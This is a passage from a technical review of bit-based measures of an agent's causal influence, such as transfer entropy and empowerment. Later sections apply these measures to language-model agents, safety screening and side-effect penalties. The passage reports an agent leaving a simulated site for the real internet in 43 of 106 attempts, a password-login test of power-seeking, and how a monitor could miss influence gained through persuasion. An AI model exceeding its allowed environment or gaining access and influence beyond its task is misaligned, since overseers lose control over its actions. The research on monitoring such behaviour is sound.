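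Lizier and Prokopenko also measured transfer entropy from cells two places away. Influence in this automaton travels only one cell per step, so the correct causal value is 0. Yet transfer entropy reached 6.00 bits at some points, in a pattern fairly similar to the one for immediate neighbours. This happened because the distant cell was correlated with the cell in between, which was the real cause. Conditioning on the cells in between removed the false signal and, unlike the flow calculation, needed only the recorded data.

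Because of this false signal, Lizier and Prokopenko recommend using causal information flow to establish the causes before measuring transfer entropy. An analyst who can neither intervene nor identify the causes in advance can start with the source that has the most statistically significant transfer entropy, condition on it, and look for the next source. They left testing this procedure to future work. It would wrongly select the gate in the rain-driven river if the forecast were not recorded.

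### A checklist for a score

*Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* recommends dealing with confounders before calculating any effect, either by making sure there are none or by finding a set of variables that accounts for them. For an agent, this leads to four checks.

1. **Randomise some of the actions.** For example, let a coin toss set the gate in one hour out of twenty, and use only those hours to calculate the mutual information between the gate and the gauge. A 4,000-hour season provides about 200 such hours. In the gate-driven river, the result is close to 1 bit. In the rain-driven river, it is close to 0, with chance contributing about 0.004 bits on average. If the program normally opens the gate more or less than half the time, the flow calculation should weight the two positions by their usual frequencies.

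Randomising also changes what the score describes. Chicharro and Ledberg argue that the effect of one part of a system on another during normal operation is well defined only if the first part acts independently of the rest. The gate meets this condition when a coin toss sets it, but not when a program sets it in response to the river. The score therefore measures what happens when somebody sets the gate, and cannot be read as the gate's share of the river's normal variation.

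2. **Record the common causes.** This is easier for a program than for an animal or a brain region, because outside events can affect a program's choices only through its inputs. These include its instructions, its memory and the clock. A complete log of the inputs therefore accounts for every common cause of the program's choices and the outcome, even those that nobody has thought of. The log should also contain the program's command to the gate, because ice or a power cut could affect the gate's actual position directly.

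3. **Check that all combinations occur.** In 1,000 hours with 10% errors, the gate is open in about 450 hours with a rain forecast and 50 hours with a dry one, and closed in about 50 and 450. Conditional transfer entropy and back-door adjustment both depend on the two groups of 50. If these groups are empty, as they are for a program without errors, a score of 0 says nothing about the gate's influence. Logging more inputs makes this problem worse, because a program that always responds in the same way to the same inputs never provides a comparison. Randomising a few actions fills in the missing combinations.

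4. **Test a pair known to be unconnected.** Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, points out that estimated transfer entropy is rarely zero even for completely unrelated series. For two fair coins tossed every hour for 4,000 hours, counting combinations of the last five tosses of each gives an average of about 0.2 bits, although the true value is 0. Kirkley's corrected version subtracts the information needed to describe how often the combinations occur.

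An unrelated pair reveals only this kind of error. To detect confounding, the analyst needs an outcome that the agent cannot affect but that shares the suspected common cause, such as a river gauge in the next valley under the same rain. If the gate also scores 0.53 bits for that gauge, the method is detecting the weather. Shuffling the log in time cannot replace this test, because it destroys the correlation that the weather creates and so makes a confounded score look significant by comparison.

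## Judging whether the bits measure what the agent produced

A score can pass all four checks even if the agent did not produce the outcome, because the checks concern only what Hall calls dependence. Production requires a process that runs from the agent to the outcome. The question of which of two robots moved a cart is about production, and it is not obvious that we can answer it with a number of bits.

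### Marks, conserved quantities and transmitted information

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1984 that a process is causal if it can transmit a mark, which is a local change that persists without further help. Red glass held in a searchlight's beam colours the light from there to the wall, so the beam is a causal process. The spot of light that the beam sweeps across the wall is not a causal process, because red glass held against the wall colours the spot only while it passes over the glass.

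This definition depends on what a process would do if nothing else interfered, and some processes have no such undisturbed state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* gives sound as one example, since it cannot exist without a medium. Defining a process by what it would do also brings back dependence, which a theory of production was supposed to avoid. Illari (2010), in *Why Theories of Causality Need Production*, reports that Salmon gave up the theory for this reason. Froeyman, in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, argues that the theory amounts to a counterfactual one, which defines causes by what would have happened otherwise.

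Phil Dowe instead used conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. In Dowe's theory, a causal process is the path that an object with a conserved quantity takes through space and time. Two processes interact if they exchange some of that quantity where they cross. Salmon moved in the same direction. *Causality and Conserved Quantities* (Dowe, 1995) describes the key change as a switch from the capacity to transmit marks to the transmission of an invariant quantity.

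A robot that pushes a cart gives it momentum, so the theory connects the robot to the cart's movement. But the theory also connects the chalking of a cue ball to the ball it later sinks, because physical processes link the two, and this seems wrong because the chalking doesn't cause the ball to go in. The theory also misses some connections, such as when a plant dies because someone forgot to water it, since the person exchanges nothing with the plant. Dowe calls such cases quasi-causation and defines them with counterfactuals. For example, bumping a billiard table prevents a shot if the bump interacts with the moving ball and the ball would otherwise have gone in. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer objects that quasi-causation plays the same role in explanations and decisions as Dowe's genuine causation, and so better deserves to be called causation.

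Another difficulty is that few sciences deal with conserved quantities. Researchers who study whether smoking causes cancer do not trace momentum or charge. Illari therefore builds on John Collier's proposal that causation is the transfer of information. Collier measures the information in an object roughly by the length of the list of yes-or-no answers needed to identify it, after compressing the list as far as possible. Two states of a system are causally connected if the same item of information passes along a channel from one to the other. In a torch, the channel runs from the switch through the battery and case to the bulb.

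Illari argues that this also solves the problem of absences. If Billy promises to meet Suzy for lunch unless he phones by noon, she knows to go when he doesn't phone. Information is transmitted without a gap, even though the physical process has one. If this account is right, a measure in bits might be just what a theory of production needs.

### Pre-emption and double prevention

Suppose that every hour a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to push a cart across a warehouse to the loading dock. If it doesn't push the cart, a backup robot does. The cart always arrives, and half the time it arrives because the first robot pushed it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because the first robot's push prevents the backup's.

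In another warehouse there is no backup, the floor slopes down to the dock, and a wedge holds the cart in place. The robot tosses a coin to decide whether to pull out the wedge. If it pulls the wedge out, the cart rolls to the dock. This is double prevention, because the robot stops the wedge from stopping the cart. Gravity moves the cart, and the robot transfers no momentum to it. Illari's example of double prevention is an escort pilot who shoots down the fighters that would have stopped a bomber.

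The table compares the scores, in bits, for both cases with those for a robot that pushes the cart on a level floor without a backup. For the direct flow, the imposed variable is the backup's push, the wedge's position, or the movement of the robot's arm.

| | Push with a backup | Pulling the wedge | Push without a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot itself moves the cart | In half of all hours | Never | In half of all hours |
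| Total causal information flow | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Transfer entropy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct causal information flow | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With a backup, the cart arrives whatever the robot does, so most of the scores are 0. The direct flow is higher because imposing the backup's behaviour stops it from reacting to the robot. Half the time the backup stays still, so the robot's choice decides whether the cart arrives, which gives 1 bit. The other half, the backup pushes and the robot's choice makes no difference, which gives 0 bits. The average is 0.5 bits.

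This 0.5 only coincidentally matches the half of all hours in which the robot moves the cart. The direct flow is 0.42 bits if the robot pushes in 90% of hours and 0 if it pushes every hour, even though it then does all the work.

The backup's scores are no better. Its direct flow is 0 bits with the robot's action imposed, because that action determines what the backup does. Its total flow is 0.31 bits, because setting the backup from outside disables its reaction to the robot. With the coin toss, the two machines move the cart equally often, but neither version of the flow gives them equal scores.

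Pulling the wedge and pushing without a backup have the same scores on all three measures. In both cases, the robot's choice determines an intermediate variable, which determines whether the cart arrives. The causal graphs and probabilities are the same, so any measure calculated only from them, including any future one, must give the same result. Such measures quantify dependence, but nobody can tell from the graph and its probabilities whether a physical process carries that dependence.

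Counting double prevention as influence seems right for most purposes. Illari quotes Schaffer's observation that pulling a trigger fires a gun by removing a catch that holds back a spring. The heating program from earlier sections works similarly, since it opens a valve and the gas supplies the energy. If we required an unbroken transfer of energy, we would have to say that the program never heats anything. Pre-emption is a more serious problem, because the robot moves the cart in every ordinary sense and still scores 0.

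Illari's account does not distinguish the robot that pushes the cart from the robot that pulls the wedge. If a missing phone call can transmit information, so can a missing wedge, and then both robots are connected to the cart in the same way.

### Why information cannot be traced like a dye

Collier requires that the very same item of information arrive at the other end. Wheeler (2018), in *How to Find Productive Causes in Big Data*, doubts that scientists could check this, and borrows an argument from Dowe. If two people push a car uphill, we can measure how much momentum each contributes, but we cannot say which part of the car's momentum came from whom. Wheeler therefore treats information as a conserved quantity, so only the total amounts before and after an interaction have to match.

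Wheeler rejects entropy as the measure of the amount of information because it depends on probabilities. If these are frequencies, they keep changing as similar events happen elsewhere, and if they are degrees of belief, a surprising result can change them. Wheeler prefers algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. Suppose two variables are both 0 throughout one record and both 1 throughout the next. The two records need equally long programs, and Wheeler takes this to fit our intuition that one variable brings about the change in the other. But a common cause that switched both variables would leave the same records, and unrelated data can also have equal complexity, so comparing amounts cannot replace checking that the items themselves match.

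Information also differs from a conserved quantity in that it can be copied. If a robot radios the result of its coin toss to five machines, each machine gains 1 bit and the robot still has the result, whereas a robot that pushes a cart loses the energy the cart gains. The information flow to all five machines together is also 1 bit, not 5.

Information about an action can also disappear. In the pre-emption case, 1 bit flows from the robot to the backup, because the backup always does the opposite of what the robot does, but the cart's arrival carries none of that information. This loss is compatible with the view, which Wheeler notes is widely held, that information is constant within a closed system. That view concerns the system's complete state, and a log of whether the cart arrived leaves out nearly all of it.

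Ay and Polani's contrast with a dye in a river, mentioned earlier, rests on this difference. If 30% of a well-mixed dye goes down one branch, so does 30% of the water, and a tiny amount of dye is enough to show this. Injected noise is less informative. If somebody reverses the decision of the robot without a backup in 1% of hours, chosen at random, the cart still follows the robot's action perfectly, so the flow is 1 bit. But the injected reversals share 0 bits with the cart's arrivals, because the robot's own coin toss hides them completely.

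The shares in Ay's later measure do add up, but in the pre-emption case they total 0 because the cart always arrives. The robot and the backup therefore get 0 bits each, although one of them moves the cart every hour.

### Scoring a single event

The scores so far are averages, but the question of who moved the cart is usually about one particular hour. The local versions of transfer entropy and causal information flow give each event its own value by calculating the logarithm in the formula for what actually happened. Local transfer entropy is negative if knowing the action made the actual outcome seem less likely.

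In the pre-emption case, local transfer entropy is 0 in every hour, so we can't use it to tell which machine moved the cart. We can use local flow if we impose what the backup actually did. Local flow is then 1 bit in the hours when the robot moves the cart and 0 bits in the hours when the backup does.

The size of the score is harder to interpret because it depends on how unusual the action was and does not measure how much the robot did. Each push scores 0.15 bits if the robot pushes in 90% of hours and 6.6 bits if it pushes in 1% of hours, even though the push and the cart are the same.

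Local transfer entropies average to the transfer entropy over a record, but Lizier and Prokopenko's local flows do not generally average to the flow. For the robot that pushes in 90% of hours, the average local flow is 0.14 bits, while the direct flow is 0.42 bits. About 0.30 bits of the direct flow come from the case in which neither machine pushes and the cart stays where it is. The backup always prevents this in the record, but an intervention on the backup can make it happen.

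*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) develops a method specifically for measuring causation in single events. One of its examples is AlphaGo, the program that defeated human champions at Go. Even a complete record of AlphaGo's neural network does not show which part of the board made it choose a particular move.

At its core, the method compares two probabilities of the outcome that occurred. The first is calculated with the possible cause fixed at its actual value while all other inputs vary, and the second with all inputs varying. Every combination of inputs gets equal weight, so an agent's habits do not affect the score.

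A cart reaches the dock if either the robot or the backup pushes it, so it arrives in three of the four combinations of pushing and not pushing. It always arrives if the robot's push is fixed, so in an hour when only the robot pushes, that push scores log₂(1 / 0.75), or 0.415 bits. The backup's inaction scores log₂(0.5 / 0.75), or −0.585 bits, and Albantakis and colleagues do not count a negative score as a cause. The method therefore identifies the robot as the cause, and the score does not depend on how often the robot pushes.

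A combination of events counts as a cause only if it contributes more than its parts do separately, and an outcome can have at most one actual cause, which may be a combination. If both machines push, each push has an effect of 0.415 bits, but the rules in the published version of *What Caused What?* don't determine which push is the actual cause. This is reasonable if the machines push together, but less so for Suzy and Billy, because a model that contains only their throws leads to the same tie even though Suzy's rock arrived first.

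The result also depends on where the time step begins. In the calculation above, the step begins with the two machines' actions. If it begins with the robot's coin toss and leaves the backup time to react, the cart arrives either way and the robot scores 0. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the actual states between the start and end of a longer period, so it cannot yet handle processes that begin but do not finish.

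Equal weighting makes the result depend on how the analyst lists the options, as it did in the section on empowerment. If the analyst lists three speeds at which the backup can push, the robot's push scores 0.19 bits instead of 0.415, even though the robot's push is the same.

The method also does not detect whether the agent produced the outcome. Suppose the cart rolls to the dock unless somebody has placed a wedge and the robot has left it in. Pulling the wedge then scores 0.415 bits, the same as a push. The published paper has a similar case, in which a bodyguard's antidote counts as the cause of a king's survival after an assassin poisons his tea. The same formula also gives 0.415 bits to a robot that makes the pulling motion when nobody has placed a wedge.

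### Recording the outcome in more detail

Pre-emption scores 0 because the log records only that the cart arrived. Suppose the log also records the time, and the cart arrives at ten past the hour if the robot delivers it and at twenty past if the backup does. Total flow, transfer entropy and empowerment then all rise from 0 to 1 bit. If the arrival times vary and identify the right machine only nine times in ten, total flow and transfer entropy are 0.53 bits. Suzy's throw also scores above 0 if the log records the time, because the bottle shatters a moment earlier when she throws.

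This reply treats an arrival at ten past and an arrival at twenty past as different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists how finely to divide events among the questions about what causes and effects are, and dividing them very finely causes a problem here. Suppose a third machine never pushes the cart, but in half of all hours, chosen at random, it drops a pebble in the cart's path that delays it by one second. If the arrival times are otherwise exact and the clock is good enough, this machine also scores 1 bit, because mutual information depends on how well we can tell outcomes apart, not on how much they differ. Describing outcomes in more detail therefore gives credit to more agents that affected how the outcome came about but not whether it did.

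Extra detail can't remove credit either. Pulling the wedge still scores 1 bit, however precise the log of the cart's roll is. More detail also can't give credit to an agent that never varies its behaviour. If the robot pushes every hour, its total flow to the arrival time, the route and every other detail is still 0 bits.

The most useful detail is the route, which a contact sensor on the cart could record by logging which machine touched it. That log already shows which machine moved the cart, and calculating bits from it adds only how unpredictable that was. An owner who wants to know what the robot produced should therefore read the log, and use the bits to judge how far the outcome depended on the robot.

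## Estimating the measures for learned agents and language models

The calculations so far used tables that list every action and every outcome. Nobody can write such a table for a language model that issues commands of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible commands.

Outcomes cause similar problems. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) point out in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* that the position of a robot arm is continuous, so a record contains each exact state only once. One therefore can't count what usually follows a state. Text can also describe the same state in many ways. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) give the example of an agent that is "at (1,2)" in one sentence and at "x=1, y=2" in another. A program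 that counts sentences treats these as two different states.

Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the probabilities, or replace the system with a simpler one whose capacity they can calculate.

### Lower bounds and approximations

A variational lower bound depends on how well a network can guess the action from its outcome. For an action A, a later state S′ and a starting state s,

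I(A ; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a | s′, s),

where H(A | s) is the entropy of the action and q is the probability that the network gives to the action the agent actually took. The two sides are equal if the network's probabilities are exactly right, and any error lowers the right-hand side. Suppose a coin toss sets a boiler and the room temperature an hour later always reveals the setting, so the true value is 1 bit. If the network gives the correct setting a probability of only 90% each time, the bound is 0.85 bits. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende applied variational methods to empowerment in 2015. Empowerment also requires a search for the best action probabilities, and an incomplete search lowers the result further.

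A contrastive estimator trains a network to pick out the real outcome of an action from a set of K candidates, of which the other K − 1 come from other cases. The common version, InfoNCE, uses the bound

I(A ; S′) ≥ average of log₂ [ e^f(a, s′) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(a, s′ⱼ) ) ],

where f is the network's score for how well an action and an outcome match. The sum includes the real outcome, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. With 256 candidates, the highest possible estimate is 8 bits, however large the true value is.

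Both bounds hold on average for cases that the network did not see in training. A network that has memorised its training cases can give a value above the true one on those cases. Subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a bound on the true difference. For example, if two true values are 3 and 2 bits, their difference is 1 bit, but lower bounds of 2.9 and 1.5 bits differ by 1.4 bits, and lower bounds of 2.2 and 1.9 bits differ by 0.3 bits.

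For continuous systems, researchers can use the linear approximation by Shah and colleagues, described in the empowerment section. It treats actions as small pushes that follow a Gaussian distribution. When there are several actions and readings, a method called water-filling divides the limited power among the possible directions of influence.

Suppose a program controls a boiler in one room and a weaker electric heater in another, with a total power limit of 10. Dividing the sensor's noise variance by the squared effect of each device gives 1 for the boiler and 5 for the heater. In water-filling, these values are the heights of a vessel's floor, and the power is 10 units of water poured over it. The surface settles at 8, so the boiler gets 7 units of power and the heater gets 3. The empowerment is ½ log₂(8/1) + ½ log₂(8/5), or 1.84 bits. If the limit were 4 or less, all the power would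 go to the boiler.

The approximation can overstate or understate the real system's empowerment. If the boiler is already near its maximum, the estimate is too high because the approximation assumes that more power would keep adding heat. For a lever that rings a bell when moved in either direction, the estimate is 0 bits because the response has no slope at the resting position.

With several agents, Shah and colleagues repeat water-filling for each agent in turn, until none can gain empowerment by changing its own action probabilities. When they simulated a flock of 125 agents this way, each seeking its own empowerment, the flock split into two bands that moved in opposite directions.

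| Method | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Counting, with few cases per combination | Usually too high |
| Counting, when almost every state occurs only once | Too low |
| Variational or contrastive bound, on new cases | Too low |
| Difference between two bounds | Either |
| Linear-Gaussian approximation | Either |

### Influence as a reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers have added estimates of influence to that reward to encourage useful behaviour.

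Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influencing each other's actions. After each action, the method calculates how the other agent's action probabilities would have differed if the first agent had acted otherwise. The reward for agent k's influence on agent j is

c = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) log₂ [ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) / Σ p(aⱼ | a′ₖ, sⱼ) p(a′ₖ | sⱼ) ],

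where sⱼ is what agent j observes, the outer sum runs over j's possible actions and the inner sum over k's alternatives. For instance, suppose k moves or stands still with equal probability, and j then walks north with probability 0.9 if k moved and 0.1 if it did not. The reward is 0.53 bits in either case.

The reward, averaged over k's actions, is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, given j's situation. Jaques and colleagues condition on j's memory as well as its observations to rule out confounders, which they can do because they built the agents and can store every input. The average is therefore a causal information flow from k's action to j's. The researchers call it a social form of empowerment, but it uses k's actual action probabilities instead of the ones that maximize the mutual information, so it is only a lower bound on the capacity.

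Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games in which agents collect apples and do best as a group if they cooperate. Groups with the reward collected more apples than groups without it. In one game, the influencing agent learned to move only when going for an apple and otherwise stand still, so its movements signaled apples that another agent could not see. Jaques and colleagues caution that an agent could also gain influence without cooperating.

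The first version of the method reads the other agent's probabilities directly from its network. In a later version, each agent learns its own model of the others. A poor model makes the estimates noisy, so agents in this version receive the reward only for influencing others they can see.

Seitzer and colleagues measured a robot's influence on objects. Their measure, causal action influence, is the mutual information between the robot's action and an object's next position, given the current state, if the robot chose uniformly among its actions. It is a causal information flow with the state imposed and the actions weighted uniformly. They note that it is also a lower bound on one-step empowerment. They show that it equals a version of Janzing's causal strength for a single state when the action probabilities do not depend on the state.

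To estimate an agent's influence on an object, Seitzer and colleagues train a network to predict the mean and variance of the object's next position, then compare its predictions for 64 randomly sampled actions. If the network's probabilities are right, the estimate is too low on average and approaches the true value as the number of sampled actions grows. With 64 actions, it can't exceed 6 bits. If the network's probabilities are wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low, and Seitzer and colleagues found that networks sometimes failed to learn how actions affect objects.

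Seitzer and colleagues tested whether the score identifies the moments when a simulated robot arm can affect an object. Its average precision was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Using the entropy of the object's next position instead gave 0.73, because entropy also includes uncertainty unrelated to the robot. When they used the score as the only reward, the arm learned within 2,000 attempts to grasp an object, lift it and hold it in the air.

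The score depends on the robot's situation, not on the action it takes. An arm that moves away from a nearby object gets the same score as one that pushes it, because in both cases another action would have led to a different outcome. The method assumes that the recorded state is complete, so that no hidden cause affects both the action and the object.

### Causal capacity

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, put an intervention into the formula for transfer entropy:

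T(a) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | s, do(a)).

T is how much setting the action to a reduces uncertainty about the next state. Its average over actions is the causal information flow given the current state, but T can be negative for individual actions. For example, the worn button from the empowerment section rings a bell half the time when pressed. If the program presses or waits with equal probability, uncertainty about the bell is 0.81 bits. Pressing raises it to 1 bit, so T is −0.19 bits, while waiting reduces it to zero, so T is 0.81 bits. The average is 0.31 bits, as before.

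Yu and colleagues consider T too hard to estimate for every action in a large world, so they keep only the entropy H(S′ | s) under a random policy, which they call causal capacity. T can't exceed this entropy, so they treat the entropy as the greatest influence an agent could have in that state. In discrete worlds, they estimate it by counting next states. In continuous worlds, they group nearby reachable states into clusters and count the clusters, so the result depends on the distances they choose.

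In a deterministic world, causal capacity equals the mutual information between a random action and the next state, so it is a lower bound on one-step empowerment. For example, if an agent can wait or press any of nine reliable buttons that ring the same bell, its causal capacity is 0.47 bits, but its empowerment is 1 bit. In a noisy world, causal capacity also counts changes that the agent does not cause. An agent locked in a room with a machine that rolls an eight-sided die would have a causal capacity of 3 bits even if it could do nothing.

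Causal capacity is still useful for its original purpose of finding places where an agent has choices, such as crossroads in a maze. Yu and colleagues used such places as intermediate goals, and their agents succeeded more often than agents trained with other methods. But a measure of influence should subtract the uncertainty that remains after each action.

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a related measure that does not approximate any of the three, including empowerment. They calculate how an agent's action changes its teammates' uncertainty about what to do, then average the effect over different orders of acting. For example, an agent that opens a door gets credit if its teammate becomes more certain to walk through it. The measure therefore credits actions that reduce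 a teammate's entropy, whereas information can flow from the agent to the teammate only if the teammate's behaviour varies.

### Empowerment of language-model agents

Song and colleagues developed EELMA, which estimates the influence of language-model agents from text records. It measures what they call effective empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given the current state. They choose the later state at random, with nearer times more likely, and average over the states the agent visits.

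The method converts each text into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state can get similar numbers. One contrastive network scores how well a later observation fits the current observation and action together, and another scores how well it fits the current observation alone. The estimate of mutual information is the average difference between the two scores. It can be too high or too low, and can even be negative, although true mutual information never is.

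Effective empowerment uses the agent's actual behaviour, so it is not a channel capacity. It is closer to transfer entropy with one past state and a longer horizon, and it shares transfer entropy's problem with common causes. An agent's goal affects both its present action and its later ones, but EELMA does not receive the goal as an input. Suppose a robot's instructions send it to one of two rooms, chosen by coin toss, and the robot turns its head towards that room before setting off. The head movement reveals the destination, so its effective empowerment would be 1 bit. Turning the robot's head from outside would not change where it goes, so the causal information flow is 0 bits.

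Song and colleagues tested EELMA in two text games: a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between rods. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with values the team calculated by counting, so the networks approximate the intended mutual information well. However, the comparison does not test for confounding, because counting uses the same records and also leaves out the goal.

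Song and colleagues then had a language model rephrase every description. In the grid, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 bits for counting. The Tower of Hanoi results are harder to interpret. The reported typical error was 0.127 bits, but the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, compared with 0.295 bits from the original descriptions. An average error of 0.270 bits is incompatible with a typical error of 0.127 bits if both use the same weights for the states.

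Effective empowerment often rose and fell with task performance. When Song and colleagues stopped asking agents to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. They also tested four models in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Empowerment correlated strongly with reward on three of the four kinds of site (0.83 to 0.94), but not in the online shop, where Song and colleagues suspect the main difficulty was reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached at most 0.16.

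The failures show why a high score does not always mean high ability. In a customer-service test where all the models failed nearly every task, smaller models scored higher because they invented many invalid commands and received many different error messages. In WebArena, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the simulated Reddit site for the real internet in 43 of 106 attempts, which raised its score but did not help it complete the tasks. Giving such behaviour a high score is a flaw in a test of ability, but a safety monitor should detect it.

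Song and colleagues also examined whether the measure could help detect power-seeking. They changed a shop's administration site so that agents had to find a password and log in. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and entering invalid ones scored −0.094 bits. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames.

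Song and colleagues write that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent seeks power, and they propose the measure as a preliminary screen for influential behaviour. The login test supports this limited use. The agent needed access to do its task, and its instructions said where to find the passwords, so the score measured a gain in access, not a motive. They add that empowerment does not capture indirect influence through other agents' beliefs and decisions, so a screen based on it could miss an agent that gains influence by persuading people.

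### Transfer entropy in conversations

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) developed semantic transfer entropy, a measure for conversations, in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*. It is the number of bits of information that one speaker's earlier messages add to a prediction of another speaker's next message, given the rest of the conversation. It is a conditional transfer entropy in which a language model supplies the probabilities.

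The first speaker's influence can be estimated by running a language model twice on the same conversation. The second run blocks the connections through which the model uses that speaker's recent messages to predict the next message. If a token has a probability of 1/4 in the normal run and 1/8 in the blocked run, the recent messages contribute 1 bit of information about that token. Averaging over tokens gives a value in bits per token.

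| Conversations | Comparison | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 generated by a language model | From speakers instructed to be flexible, or rigid | 0.52, or 0.46 |
| 300 requests for charity donations | From persuader to listener, or the reverse | 1.70, or 0.05 |
| 133 therapy sessions | From therapist to client in low-quality sessions, or high-quality ones | 1.62, or 0.76 |

The main effects had the same direction with three language models, but their sizes varied. In generated conversations between a flexible and a rigid speaker, for example, the flow from the flexible speaker was 0.51 bits with one model and 0.39 bits with another. Values from different models are therefore not comparable.

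Goodall and colleagues describe the measure as predictive and accept a causal interpretation only if the conversation's statistics do not change over time, no hidden factor affects both speakers, and the language model's probabilities are adequate. These conditions are hard to meet in a real conversation, where the topic changes and both speakers respond to the same events. Blocking the connections intervenes on the language model, not on the speakers, so it does not show how the listener would have replied to a different message.

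The charity results do not measure how persuasive anyone was either. Personal stories and appeals to credibility were associated with lower values, which Goodall and colleagues attribute to content that helps little in predicting the reply. The values may also be too high, because the language models were trained without blocked connections and some of the loss in accuracy may come from the blocking itself.

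### Shuffled data and agents that are still learning

Analysts usually check whether chance could explain a transfer entropy estimate by comparing it with estimates from shuffled data. They shuffle the source's actions, recalculate the transfer entropy, and repeat this a few hundred times. They call the original estimate significant if it is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. If the agents are unconnected, the estimate should still come out significant about 5% of the time.

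Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the test gives false positives while agents are still learning. They trained agents in two games, a social dilemma and a coordination game. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 2% by about round 7,800 and stayed there for the rest of the 12,000 training rounds. They then applied the test to pairs of agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. It gave false positives for 100% of 2,000 pairs in the social dilemma and 99.95% in the coordination game.

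The cause is a shared trend. Early in training, both agents often choose an action that later becomes rare, so when one agent takes it, training is probably at an early stage and the other agent is more likely to take it too. Shuffling spreads the source's actions over the whole run, which removes their information about the stage of training. The original series therefore predicts the other agent's actions better than the shuffled ones do, even though neither agent influences the other. The stage of training is a common cause, like the weather in the gate example.

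Papadopoulos and Psannis compared several remedies. The table shows how often each falsely reported an influence.

| Method | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling, whole run | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shifting the source in time instead of shuffling it | 100% | 98.2% |
| Using only rounds 8,000 to 12,000 | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Conditioning on the stage of training | 5.05% | 8.55% |
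| Shuffling only within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, which preserves the trend because each action stays in its original part of the series. The number of blocks mattered little between 16 and 256. When they added links of known strength to the social dilemma data, block shuffling detected 82.5% of them, compared with 58% for conditioning. But it can miss an influence that changes slowly, since the shuffled series keep slow changes too.

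None of the remedies worked fully when four agents learned together in the social dilemma. The false-positive rate was 8.2% with only the late rounds, 9.8% with shuffling within blocks and about 20% with conditioning. Ignoring small values does not help either, because the false influences overlap in size with the real ones. In a simulator, researchers can avoid this source of drift by stopping the learning and then recording new games, but the result describes the trained agents and not the training period.

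Goodall and colleagues used shuffled conversations to decide how many past turns to include in the charity data. Drift within a conversation, such as a gradual change of topic, could distort that choice in the same way.

### What to state with an estimate

Papadopoulos and Psannis found that the mutual information between a learning agent's observations and actions can differ from one training run to another. A value from one run therefore describes that run, not the training method. For this and the other reasons above, a report of an estimate should state:

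- whether the action probabilities are actual, uniform or optimised, and how many actions and time steps the estimate covers
- which variables the analyst imposed or conditioned on, and which known influences on the agent are missing, such as its goal or memory
- whether the probabilities come from interventions, a learned model or a log
- the estimator, the likely direction of its error, and any upper limit
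- how the estimator performed on a similar system with a known answer, including one with no influence
- whether the agents were still learning, and how the analyst shuffled the data
- the unit, such as bits per action or per token, and the variation between runs

For example, a report on the charity conversations could state that the conditional transfer entropy from persuader to listener was 1.70 bits per token, with a standard deviation of 1.46. It would add that the estimate used Llama 3.2 3B and covered the last 16 turns of 300 conversations, and that it measures prediction rather than causal influence because nobody intervened on what the persuaders said.

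## Penalising an agent's own influence to prevent side effects

The designer of a reinforcement-learning agent usually writes a reward that covers only the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because doing so does not lower its reward. The designer could add a penalty for each thing the robot must not damage, but the list would never be complete.

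A measure of influence seems to offer one penalty that covers all of them:

total reward = task reward − β × influence,

where β is the price of one unit of influence. The agent can still change the world when its task is worth the price. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that breaks a vase to save time with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Suppose walking round the vase costs 1 point, an omelette earns 50 points, and the penalty for breaking either the vase or the eggs is 5 points. The robot then walks round the vase but still breaks the eggs.

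A good value for β is hard to find. The agent causes damage if β is too low and does nothing if it is too high. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent begins to work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to behaving dangerously.

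### What researchers have run

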